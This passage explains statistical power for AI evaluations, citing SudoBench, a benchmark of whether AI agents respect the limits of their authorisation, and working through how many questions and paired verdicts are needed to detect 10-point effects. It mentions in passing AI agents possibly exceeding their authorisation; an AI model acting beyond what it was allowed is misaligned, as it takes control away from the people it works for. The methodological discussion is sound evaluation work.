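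Many tests are too small to detect a 10-point effect. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorisation, uses 45 scenarios for each comparison. By its own calculation, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 18.5 points if verdicts differ in ten scenarios, and rises to 42.4 points if they differ in all 45.

Suppose the first invented grader's four verdicts on each question vary independently around the rates in the table. Detecting the 10-point effect of the reasoning then takes 138 questions if all the answers are right and 248 if they are all wrong. Using all four cells and averaging the two comparisons within each question lowers the number to 97 questions, or 388 verdicts. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about four times as many, 385 questions and 1,540 verdicts, because the interaction is the difference between two noisy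 differences. A set of 400 questions would be enough for every case described here.

A standard sample-size calculator can give about half the required number of pairs, so its assumptions are worth checking. Kotawala compared five formulas and tools on an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between the paired results. The correct number of pairs was 1,028. Three of the five gave 515 after the usual adjustment for pairing, because their output covers the variation in only one of the two conditions.
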